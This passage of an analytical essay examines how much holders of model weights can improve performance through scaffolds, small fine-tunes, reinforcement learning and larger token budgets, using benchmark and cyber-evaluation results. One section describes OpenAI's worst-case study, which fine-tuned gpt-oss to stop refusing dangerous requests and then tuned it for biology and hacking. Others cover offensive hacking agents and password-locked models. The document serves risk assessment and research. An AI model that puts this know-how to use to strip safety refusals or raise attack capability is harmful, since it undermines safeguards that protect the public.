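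Liu and Han tested whether changing the scaffold affects results more than rerunning the same one. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as a rerun, while changing the model changed 26%. No scaffold was consistently best. However, a test with 45 tasks would detect even a true difference of 13 points only about half the time, so the larger set of 445 tasks is more informative. On that set, eight of twelve differences between scaffolds were almost certainly under 5 points.

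One exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which did 8 to 9 points worse in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. OpenCode does not ask a model to continue when a reply hits the length limit, and 34 attempts ended that way, and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit seemed to help on the affected tasks. Another exception was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which did 14 points better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hardest tasks, though the two scaffolds were less than 2 points apart on the larger set. A holder who chose a scaffold for one of these models based on the other's results would choose the wrong one.

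SWE-bench Verified also allows a rough comparison over time. The gap was 29 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For Opus 4.5, *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, cites practitioners' reports of 4 to 10 points between standard and custom scaffolds. For Opus 5.5, Liu and Han found about 2 points between the best and worst of their three scaffolds. These comparisons measure different things, and a model that solves over 90% of the tasks has little left to gain. But the scaffolds also differed little on the 45 hardest tasks, where Opus 5.5 still failed about a fifth. It solved 36 or 37 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the same tasks with Opus 5, a year-old release of Claude Code came within one task of the current one.

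Developers now train models to work as agents, so the models probably do some of the work that scaffolds used to do. This fits METR's 2024 result, in which most of the gain also came from post-training.

Public rankings often show larger differences than these experiments. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* finds large gaps between scaffolds for the same model on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.0. Teams in these rankings choose their own scaffolds and can tune them to the test, so their scores are closer to what determined specialists achieve but may be less useful for predicting performance on other tasks.

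Beyond software repair, only scattered figures exist for the newest models. On 101 tasks that involve building financial models in spreadsheets, Snorkel AI lists GPT-6 Astra at 15.8% in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT, or about 16 tasks against 8. Those numbers are too small to rule out luck, but users of the ordinary chat product may be getting half as much from the model. GPT-6 Astra gained little from more effort on another Snorkel AI test, which measures how well code holds up over a series of changes. It scored 16.3% at very high effort and 14.8% at medium effort, a difference of three steps out of 196, for about three times the cost. The two runs also used different scaffold versions.

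### Where the large gaps are

Most large gaps on recent models occur when the default setup leaves out something the model could use, such as its own earlier reasoning, enough tokens or a suitable scaffold. Fixing the setup usually takes few resources once somebody has found the fault, but finding it is difficult. The CORE-Bench team and the organisers of ARC-AGI-3 both missed such a fault at first. Starting from a base model would also leave a large gap, but few holders of open weights need to start there.

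The gap also varies by task. It is smallest for software repair in a decent free scaffold, usually under 5 points and occasionally 8 to 14. It is larger in expert mathematics, long searches with feedback, unfamiliar games and assistant work that takes many steps. On these tasks, a model can use a lot of time, or developers have probably trained it less. Capability alone doesn't predict the size of the gap, since Opus 4.7 gained more from a good scaffold than weaker models did on hard questions but less on easy ones.

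For a small holder with a popular open model and ordinary programming work, these results support the view that elicitation takes few resources and spreads. They support it less for a hospital or a law firm, whose tasks resemble neither software repair nor any public test. The late-2026 experiments also compared only scaffolds that anyone can get. None compared a free scaffold with months of private work by a well-resourced team on the same open weights, which is the comparison the first view is about.

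## Whether elicitation reveals an ability or teaches it

A scaffold doesn't change a model's weights, so any improvement in the score comes from the tools and from what the model could already do. Fine-tuning does change the weights, so a higher score could come from unlocking an existing ability or from teaching a new one, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. A small holder may be able to unlock a latent ability with a few examples and a rented machine, as researchers did with password-locked models. Teaching a missing ability is harder for a small holder because it takes enough data to convey the whole ability and enough training for the model to absorb it, and rich holders have more data and can do more training.

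Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) make the same connection in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. They think people with limited resources could bring out a model's latent ability, but would face a higher and more predictable barrier if they had to teach the model a new one.

The size of the training set doesn't show whether training unlocked an ability or added one. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* discusses the main objection to seeing post-training as elicitation, which is that training on very large datasets looks like teaching. Models kept improving with up to 14.3 million instructions from OpenMathInstruct 2, a collection of mathematics exercises, while a rough industry norm for good instruction training is 1 million prompts. But a team that uses 14 million examples may get most of its gain from a small fraction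 of them.

### Training a handful of parameters

Researchers can test whether training reveals an ability or teaches it by limiting how much the training can change, as Kane and colleagues did to detect hidden behaviours. A handful of parameters can't hold a new ability, so if training only those parameters greatly improves a model, the model must already have had most of the ability.

Donoway and others tried this in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), by training a few randomly chosen parameters and leaving the rest fixed. They measured the result as a share of what full fine-tuning achieves:

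recovered share = (score with a few parameters trained − score before) ÷ (score with all parameters trained − score before)

Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. These counts are upper bounds, since a better choice of parameters might achieve the same recovery with fewer.

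The relationship between the number of parameters and the recovered share fitted a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. With the number of parameters on a logarithmic scale, a logistic curve that passes through 50% at 100 parameters and 95% at 10,000 would give about 19% at 10 parameters and 81% at 1,000. The pattern held across task formats, subjects, model sizes and model families, as well as for reasoning models and with more inference compute. However, the comparison starts from base models, so part of the recovered gap may be little more than learning what an answer should look like.

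*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) shows large gains from training even fewer parameters with reinforcement learning. The table gives the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 2024 model, on six mathematics tests.

| Parameters trained | Average score | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3 | 0% |
| 13 | 50.1 | 66% |
| 196 | 53.2 | 87% |
| 392 | 54.4 | 95% |
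| 7.6 billion (all) | 55.2 | 100% |

Thirteen parameters take up 26 bytes, the same as the phrase "think it through carefully" in a text file. They can probably store less than that. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found that full fine-tuning can store about 3.95 bits per parameter, and at that rate 13 parameters would hold about 51 bits, or six letters. Each of the 13 numbers does shift many of the model's weights at once, but in a fixed pattern with a random component, which contains no mathematics. It therefore seems very unlikely that the training taught the model to solve competition problems.

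Some of the gain may come from fixing how the model responded to one particular setup rather than from improving its mathematical ability. Morris and colleagues report that training 13 parameters raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 76% to 91%. But in a separate comparison that takes its starting scores from earlier work, the same model scores 88.2% before this training. Morris and colleagues also note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining, and Llama models needed more parameters for the same result.

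### Few parameters, but plenty of data and work

The 26 bytes are the product of a lot of training, so these figures don't show that anyone can do this in an afternoon. Morris and colleagues went through all 7,500 GSM8K training problems three times and had the model attempt each one four times per pass, which makes 90,000 graded attempts per run. To find a good learning rate, they tried seven, with three runs each, for a total of about 1.9 million attempts for a single row of results.

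Training only 13 parameters also took skill, because the standard software for running models did not support such small add-ons. The team merged the changes into the full model at every step and corrected for the numerical errors this caused. The training also still required a machine that could run all 7.6 billion of the model's parameters.

The number of parameters needed also depends on the training method. With 13 parameters, supervised training, in which the model imitates worked solutions, reached only 83% on GSM8K, and with 120 it reached 84%, compared with 95% for reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because worked solutions contain much irrelevant wording, which the model cannot distinguish from the parts that matter. A grade of right or wrong carries at most one bit, but that bit is relevant to the task. So if a holder trains a few parameters on worked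 solutions and sees little improvement, the model may still have the ability.

On the other hand, once somebody has found and published the 13 numbers, any holder of the same model can copy them for nothing.

### Counting the bits a model absorbs

Donoway and colleagues' 2026 paper proposes a more direct measure, excess description length. It is an estimate of how much useful information a model takes from its training data. Each training example has a label, which is the answer the model should give. Before the model learns from a label, its loss on that label is

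ℓ = −log₂(probability the model gave to the right answer)

A loss of 3 bits means that the model gave the right answer a probability of one in eight, and a loss of 1 bit means one in two. With *n* examples and a final average loss of *L* on unseen test examples,

excess description length = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − *n* × *L*

Suppose four labels take 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits to encode, 5 bits in total, and the trained model's loss on new examples is 0.5 bits per label. Encoding four new labels with the trained model would take 4 × 0.5 = 2 bits, so the model has absorbed 5 − 2 = 3 bits. If the labels were random choices among eight options, each of the original and new labels would take 3 bits, and the difference would be 12 − 12 = 0. The model might memorise all four labels, but it would have learned nothing that helps it predict a fifth.

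Donoway and colleagues expect different patterns depending on whether the ability was already there:

| | Eliciting | Teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Bits absorbed per example, as the dataset grows | Fall from the start | Can rise first, then fall |
| Total bits absorbed, relative to the improvement | Few | Many |
| Bits per trained parameter beyond which a small add-on does worse than full fine-tuning | About 0.01 to 0.1 | More than 1 |

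The first row is the most useful. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model might reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One example can show it which kind of reply is wanted, and a second adds little. Now suppose a task requires 1,000 separate facts, all equally common, and the model knows none of them. After a few dozen examples, it still can't answer nearly all the test questions, so its score has barely improved. In Donoway and colleagues' simplified model of this case, the bits absorbed per example peak after about 1,790 examples, when the model has seen 83% of the facts. Seeing all of them takes about 7,500 examples on average.

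A companion study tested the predictions on arithmetic and reasoning tasks, using Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a model trained on simple stories. The best evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers knew what had changed in the model, because they had first taught it a skill such as multiplication. When the model then learned a task that depends on that skill, the pattern changed from teaching to eliciting, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of 10 to 100.

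The measure has several weaknesses. It depends on the training settings. A low learning rate keeps the early losses high, which adds bits even if the model and data are the same. Learning the answer format can make the bits per example fall at first, so a small dataset may produce the pattern expected from elicitation even when the model lacks the ability. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer, without the words around it. Rare cases have little effect on the measure. If a hospital's model learns a rule that saves one bit per note on 2% of its case notes, the average improvement is 0.02 bits per note, although the rule may matter a lot to those patients.

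### Reinforcement learning and base models

Donoway and colleagues analyzed only supervised fine-tuning, but the longest dispute is about reinforcement learning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and visual problems. It counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts was right, with *k* as high as 1,024 in some tests.

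The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but their base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. During one training run, the success rate on single attempts at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

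For example, suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%. Training raises the success rate on A to 90%, but the model stops using the approach that occasionally worked on B.

| | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average success in one attempt | 5.5% | 45% |
| Average success within 256 attempts | 96% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning of this kind makes a model more reliable at what it can already do but adds no new reasoning. To check whether a base model had reached right answers by luck over so many attempts, they read its solutions to the 25 hardest word problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. By contrast, distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's solutions, raised the success rate at every number of attempts, which suggests that it taught the model something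 new.

If they are right, a holder with a base model and an automatic checker can get many of the same answers as the trained model by making more attempts. The holder then pays for extra computing on every task instead of paying once for training.

Yue and colleagues did not settle whether a model trained for much longer would overtake the base model, and their models worked alone, without repeated interaction with tools or an environment. Several replies took up these points or questioned their conclusion. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) cites two from 2025, in which Wen and colleagues argued that the training does encourage correct reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues argued that models acquire new skills by combining old ones. Another team reported in 2025 that prolonged training expands the set of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize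 Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar case for training on a planned sequence of tasks.

Experiments from late 2026 mostly support Yue and colleagues on mathematics and science. In *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), reinforcement learning improved Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points on single attempts, but the share of problems it solved within 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the reasoning models they started from. Each model answered each problem eight times, and Yang split the change in the average score into three parts:

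change = finishing + reliability + reach

Finishing is the gain from completing more answers before the tokens run out. Reliability is the gain from being right more often when the model finishes. Reach is the gain on problems that the starting model finished and got wrong all eight times, minus the corresponding loss when the two models' roles are reversed.

Where the starting models often ran out of tokens, most of the change came from finishing, and those models closed most of that gap themselves when given more tokens. Where they had enough tokens, the gain was mainly in reliability. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any test set. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and just five held up after more attempts and a closer reading.

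These results don't rule out that reinforcement learning can teach abilities. Yang's starting models had already learned from stronger models, so much of the teaching may have happened before reinforcement learning began. The definition of reach is also strict. For ProRL v2, a model made by prolonged training, reach rises to 6.7 points if it includes problems that the starting model never solved and sometimes failed to finish.

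Reinforcement learning may also have a different effect when models use tools. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model with a search tool. On questions where each search depended on the previous one, reinforcement learning enlarged the set of questions the model could answer, while supervised training on the same data shrank it. Reinforcement learning made no difference on pure reasoning. The paper attributes the improvement to search strategies that the model already used occasionally and that reinforcement learning made common. The experiment was small, with 200 training problems and ten paragraphs to search.

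People disagree partly because they draw the line between revealing an ability and teaching it in different places. If a model finds a solution once in 100,000 attempts, the ability is in the weights, but a holder who can make only 100 attempts will almost never see it. For that holder, training that makes the solution common has the same effect in practice as teaching it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the debate unresolved and suggests that the answer depends on the starting point. It suggests that the training sharpens what a model already does well and may produce new behaviour near the limit of its competence.

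On problems well beyond that edge, reinforcement learning has no correct answers to reward. To get around this, Yang tried five ways of giving an 8-billion-parameter model the physical setup of problems it almost never solved. The help changed what the model did during training, but Yang could not show that it improved results on new problems more than ordinary training did. A holder in this position probably needs worked solutions from an expert or a stronger model.

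### What a small holder can infer

The easiest way to check whether a model already has an ability is to reword the question. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models several versions of the same factual and mathematical questions. For up to 23% of questions, the answer changed between right and wrong when the wording changed. A model that is right on at least one version probably has the knowledge but retrieves it unreliably, so better prompting may be enough to elicit it. The holder needs to know the right answers and to allow for luck. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses afresh on each of ten wordings has a 94% chance of being right at least once. Faghih and colleagues used open questions, which are much harder to guess correctly.

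If rewording the prompt fails, the holder can fine-tune the model on a small set of examples and test it on new cases. A large gain from fifty examples is good evidence that most of the ability was already there, provided the gain doesn't come only from better answer formatting. Slow learning is much weaker evidence that the ability was missing. Gemma 3, a 2025 model, can write modern Greek but had no tendency to do so unprompted. When Kane and colleagues trained it to answer English questions in Greek, they had to train at least 25% of the parameters in the fine-tuning add-on to get close to the full effect. For expressions of distress, to which Gemma was already prone, 5% was enough.

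The formal measures are hard to use in practice. Calculating a recovered share requires the score after full fine-tuning, and few holders could fully fine-tune a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro. A holder could compare a small add-on with a larger one instead, but the result would then be a share of what the larger add-on achieves. Excess description length needs only an ordinary training log and a test set, but a single figure means little. The holder would have to repeat the measurement, with the same settings, on one task the model clearly knows and one it clearly doesn't, and see which figure is closer to the one for its own task.

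It is also uncertain whether these findings apply to very large models. Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95% of their best score, which is encouraging for holders of very large open models. But their main results are for models with up to 8 billion parameters, and Yang's largest model has 32 billion.

A law firm that gets a big improvement from fine-tuning a model on fifty annotated contracts has little reason to pay for 50,000. If it gets no improvement, it still doesn't know whether the model lacks the ability or the learning rate was wrong.

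## What labour, money and computing power buy

A holder can learn from a few examples and a short training run that its model has an ability, but not how much better the model would get if the holder spent a hundred times as much. Rich holders will get far more out of the same weights if results keep improving with spending, but a small holder can nearly match them on a modest budget if the gains soon level off.

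### OpenAI's attempt to push gpt-oss to its limit

Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous someone else could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had technical experts, good training software and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars, but who could not train such a model from scratch. They then played the attacker, using the reinforcement-learning system that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models, and few holders of an open model have a system as good.

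The team first trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. They then trained one version to perform as well as possible in biology using a web browser, and another to do the same in cybersecurity using a command line. OpenAI released neither version.

The biology version improved substantially on many tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer. On one set of long questions, the released model scored zero because it declined to answer, while the tuned version beat the experts' score of about 20%. The tuned version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, although the team had trained it specifically for this.

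The same effort achieved almost nothing in cybersecurity. The score on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In five simulated networks, every version of the model scored zero unless the team gave it hints. Three further methods, including training on a stronger model's solutions, added no more than four percentage points each. Removing refusals could not help because the released model had never refused these tasks, and the browser rarely helped. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as bad time management, clumsy use of tools and giving up too early. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to work with tools, so further training on hacking could bring out little additional ability.

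Neither version overtook o3, a closed OpenAI model from April 2025. In biology, the tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On four tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the two models scored about the same on average. In cybersecurity, o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss.

The tuned biology model was generally slightly more capable than the other open models. It averaged 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing on SecureBio's tests, and was about level with Kimi K2 on one of OpenAI's tests. Wallace and colleagues tuned only their own model, so their results probably understate what a skilled team could have got from the other models.

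According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither version reached the "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The result was convenient for OpenAI, which wanted to release the model. Wallace and colleagues also list reasons they may have missed something, including small training sets and simple scaffolds.

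Time was another constraint. METR (2025), an external review of the method, made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI had asked only for ones it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. A patient attacker with the same money would have had more time.

The study partly supports two of the three views. A well-resourced holder got more out of the weights in biology, where the model stopped refusing and also became somewhat more capable. But the best training system available did not make gpt-oss clearly better than a stronger model that was four months old, which suggests that having good weights matters more than working hard on weaker ones.

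### What eight hours of computing bought

A tiny budget can have a large effect on a model with more room to improve. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tests improvements made with eight hours on one H100, a high-end graphics processor, and no help from people or stronger models. The model was Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from 2024 with 32 billion parameters, and the tasks were hacking puzzles from a competition for high-school students. The study compared repeated attempts, longer runs, better prompts, further training and changes to the scaffold. Within this budget, the success rate rose by more than 40% in relative terms, roughly equivalent to solving 14 puzzles instead of 10.

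At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, eight hours cost $16. A budget of $1 million would pay for 500,000 hours, about a quarter of the 2.1 million it took to train gpt-oss-120b. The two studies can't be compared directly, since Wei and colleagues used easier puzzles and a model with much less training as an agent. Still, $16 of computing visibly improved one model's hacking, while OpenAI's resources hardly improved the other's. The gain from spending seems to depend heavily on how much the developer has already done.

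### Two hacking contests

OpenAI's study had one well-resourced team. By contrast, Petrov and Volkov of Palisade Research ran two contests in March 2025 that let anyone enter an AI agent, with $7,500 in prizes. They invited nine startups that sell AI for offensive security, and none accepted, though one other startup volunteered. The remaining entrants included a frontier AI laboratory, academic researchers and private individuals.

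| Agent | Who entered it | Hours of work reported | First contest (20 tasks) | Second contest (62 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | Security startup | About 500 | 19 | 20 |
| Claude Code with a prompt for such puzzles | Palisade | None, off the shelf | 19 | 5 |
| FCT | Frontier laboratory | Not reported | 19 | Did not enter |
| Imperturbable | Individual | 17 | 19 | Did not enter |
| Cyagent | Researchers | Not reported | 18 | Did not enter |
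| Project S1ngularity | Individual | Not reported | 14 | Did not enter |
| React&Plan | Palisade | Not reported | 14 | 2 |
| Aider | Palisade | Not reported | Did not enter | 3 |

In the first contest, a startup that put in 500 hours of work solved no more tasks than an off-the-shelf tool or an individual who put in 17 hours. At $100 an hour, the startup's work would have cost $50,000 and the individual's $1,700. The individual adapted two existing scaffolds, mainly by rewriting prompts so that the model inspected a task carefully before choosing a strategy. If elicitation were cheap, it would spread this way, with people adapting tools after others had done most of the work. Palisade's own React&Plan scaffold, built for such puzzles, solved five fewer tasks than the general-purpose Claude Code.

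But the first contest could hardly have shown an advantage for the 500 hours, since four agents solved all but one of the tasks and a better system could only finish faster. CAI ranked first among the AI entries because ties went to the quicker team, though Claude Code was right behind it.

On the harder tasks, the startup's system, CAI, solved 20 and the off-the-shelf tool solved five. A good part of that lead came from one missing feature, because about two thirds of the tasks required the agent to work with other machines and Palisade hadn't designed its setup to do so. The tool's five solutions came from the roughly 21 tasks it could properly attempt. The results don't show how many of CAI's 20 required other machines, so it's unclear how much of the lead a few days' work on network access would have removed.

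The second contest did not include the 17-hour agent, so there is no measurement between almost no work and 500 hours. The entries also differed in their models and in the skill of the people behind them, so hours are only one possible explanation for the difference in results. The safest inference is that extra labour soon stops helping on easy, self-contained tasks, while more complex tasks require someone to build what the standard tool lacks, which may take 20 hours or 500.

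### Longer runs

Computing time is easier to measure than labour because researchers can raise the token budget and leave everything else alone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has done this most thoroughly. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the company Irregular from March 2026, let frontier models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Every doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In symbols,

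success rate = *a* + *b* × log₂(tokens)

where *b* is the gain from one doubling.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase in tokens, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. The first doubling takes 2 million more tokens, while the last, from 25 million to 50 million, takes 25 million more for the same gain.

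The next table shows the intermediate steps and how many tokens the holder uses per success, assuming every attempt uses its whole budget.

| Tokens per attempt | Success rate | Tokens spent per success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | 40 million |
| 4 million | 10% | 39 million |
| 8 million | 16% | 51 million |
| 16 million | 21% | 76 million |
| 50 million | 30% | 167 million |

A holder who has many similar tasks and doesn't need to solve any particular one should therefore stop early on each and move to the next. AISI and Irregular also found that the cost per success on difficult tasks fell at first and then rose. Someone who needs one specific hard task done can't switch to another. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

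It is tempting to conclude from such falling returns that rich holders gain little. But under this formula, a holder who spends *k* times as much per task as another is ahead by

*b* × log₂(*k*)

whatever the smaller budget is. With 5.4 points per doubling, ten times the tokens means a lead of 18 points. If prices halve and both holders buy twice as many tokens, both improve and the lead stays the same, until the richer one runs out of tasks it can solve.

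Larger token budgets also let models complete longer tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) measures security tasks by how long they take a person, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, this length rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. This seems to be because the number of tokens a task requires grows almost in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions, and a week's work billions. A small budget therefore rules out the longest tasks first, and a holder with a small budget may never learn that its model can do them.

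AISI's longest exercise is a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens, and was still making progress at the limit. McFadyen and colleagues found that a later version of the model levelled off within the same limit, at an average that was high but short of full completion. So even for this exercise, it is unclear how much a billion tokens would add.

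### Where extra computing helps less

AISI tested closed models, but open ones can show similar gains on hacking puzzles. In *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026), the open-weight model DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% of the Cybench puzzles when spending was capped at $0.80 per puzzle, and 86.4% when the cap was $2.10. The higher cap raised total spending by about 60%. GPT-5.5, a closed model, solved 94.1% under the higher cap and cost slightly less overall than DeepSeek, even though DeepSeek's prices are lower.

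By contrast, a larger budget barely helped DeepSeek in a test of defensive work, in which agents searched a fictional company's security logs to reconstruct two attacks. Doubling its spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 per question raised its score from 73.0% to 73.9%. It used its tools 4,450 times under the lower limit, while Claude Opus 4.8 used them 603 times and scored 93.9%. Kassianik and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the models chose their searches, which a larger budget doesn't improve. The exercise has been public for years and some models could answer part of it without the logs, so the absolute scores are less reliable than the lack of improvement.

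Even for a single model, the benefit of more thinking varies greatly by subject. According to OpenAI's model card, raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score on a 2025 mathematics competition from 50.4% to 92.5%, but its HealthBench score only from 53.0% to 57.6%. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and little where feedback is weak. Mathematics partly fits this, since a model can test an answer by working backwards or trying another method, but it cannot check advice to a patient in these ways.

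Returns also shrink within ordinary budgets. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), which tests agents on real software flaws, going from 30 to 60 minutes per task improved results substantially, and a further 30 minutes improved them less.

### Time in place of a better scaffold

A holder who can't build a good scaffold can sometimes let the model run longer instead. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks with time limits. Under the standard limits, GPT-5.4 did about 20 percentage points better in OpenAI's Codex scaffold than in one called Terminus-2. When the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long, most of that gap disappeared, and the gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to 5, because Codex had mainly made the models faster.

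This resembles Lewis's finding that a large context window could replace a scaffold that managed a small one. In both cases, a holder can use more computing power to get a result that another holder gets through engineering. Waiting may suit a charity that wants a database repaired by Monday, but not a company whose customers expect an answer in a minute. The longer limit also costs less than it might seem to, because an agent stops when it has finished.

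Two small Qwen 3.5 models and Google's Gemma 4 31B solved many more tasks as their time budgets grew, but their results levelled off below those of larger models. GLM 5.1 reached a high score with a much smaller budget than the others. A small holder may therefore save more by picking an efficient model than by carefully tuning an inefficient one.

### One long run or many short ones

A holder can spend a large budget on one long attempt or on several separate ones. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares these choices using Elo ratings, the scale used to rank chess players. Suppose one holder makes ten attempts and another makes a hundred, all independent and equally good on average, and each holder keeps its best result. The best of all 110 is equally likely to be any of them, so the holder with a hundred attempts is favoured by 10 to 1, which equals a 400-point lead on the Elo scale. Making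 ten times as many independent attempts therefore always adds 400 points, provided the holder can recognise the best result.

Continuing to run a single agent is worthwhile only if it improves faster than this rate. The study tracked four agent systems on four benchmarks as they used from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All of them kept improving, but each gained less and less from a tenfold increase in tokens, and eventually less than 400 points. From then on, starting a new run was a better use of tokens than continuing the old one. When this happened depended on the system and the task.

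McFadyen and colleagues made a similar comparison by splitting each test's maximum budget into ten equal parts. The table compares the average share of tasks solved by one long run with the average share solved by at least one of ten short runs that together used the same number of tokens. A HealthBench task counts as solved if its answer scored above the median.

| Test | One long run | Ten short runs | Total budget at which splitting starts to pay, tokens |
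|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

On the last three tests, an agent works through a task in many steps, and a short run ends before the agent makes useful progress. Newer models also gained less from splitting one long run into several short ones, and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long run on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench.

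The large gain on HealthBench is also the hardest to use, because a clinic would have to pay for both the tokens and a doctor to pick out the good answer. Cheap computing is worth more to holders who already have a reliable way to check results.

Repeated attempts become expensive when they resemble one another. Wallace and colleagues estimated how many attempts gpt-oss would need on professional hacking puzzles, using the formula

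success within *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*)

where *p* is the success rate of one attempt and *α* shows how independent the attempts are. If *p* is 5% and the attempts are fully independent (*α* = 1), about 27 of them give a 75% chance of success. If *α* is 0.5, the same chance takes about 730. For gpt-oss, the estimate was 367 attempts to reach 75%.

A rich holder may be able to make that many attempts when it uses its own machines to search public code for flaws. Both Wallace and colleagues and Wei and colleagues point out that, against a live system, each failure may lock an account or alert the defenders. Spending more money doesn't undo a failed first attempt.

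### Who can pay for long runs

Most organisations can afford a single long run. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and every run cost less than $60. Some of Irregular's hardest tasks cost nearly $100 per run. At these prices, cost matters mainly to companies with huge numbers of routine tasks, which may well choose a small budget per task despite being much richer.

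Experiments cost more than single answers. To find out which budget suits its work, a holder might run 100 tasks five times each, which would cost $5,000 at $10 a run. An AI company can easily afford that, but it is a large expense for a charity, which will probably choose a budget without testing.

The difference grows with the length of the task. Each run of 50 million tokens cost less than $60, so a billion tokens would cost less than $1,200 at the same prices. A task that needs 5 billion tokens could cost up to $6,000 per attempt, or $60,000 for ten attempts. A small holder might afford only one attempt and would learn little if it failed.

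A small holder won't necessarily save money by running an open model on its own hardware. The released version of gpt-oss-120b fits on one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, but the heavily compressed file of Kimi K3.1 Pro is 1.4 terabytes and would need at least 18 of them just to load. Most small holders would have to rent computing power, and would then pay for tokens much as they would with a closed model.

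A holder also cannot always make up for a smaller model by running it longer. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a model with a tenth of the training compute of a larger one needed 1.6 million tokens to match it on a test of graduate-level science, 14 times the roughly 111,000 that the larger model used. Past a certain point, further tokens brought no improvement.

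As spending increases, people's work tends to keep improving for longer than an agent's. In a note on measuring ability, METR (2026) depicts this pattern and considers it accurate for most tasks today, though it may change. A holder whose agent has stopped improving may therefore gain more from an hour of an expert's attention than from another ten million tokens, if it has access to an expert.

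## Whether AI models can do the elicitation

A startup in Palisade's hacking contests reported spending about 500 hours on its agent, and few small holders could pay for that much work. If an AI model can write the prompts and scaffolds instead, anyone can buy this kind of labour. The $50,000 scaffold in the earlier example had to be used on 25,000 tasks to recover its cost. If a model could build it for $500, 250 tasks would be enough.

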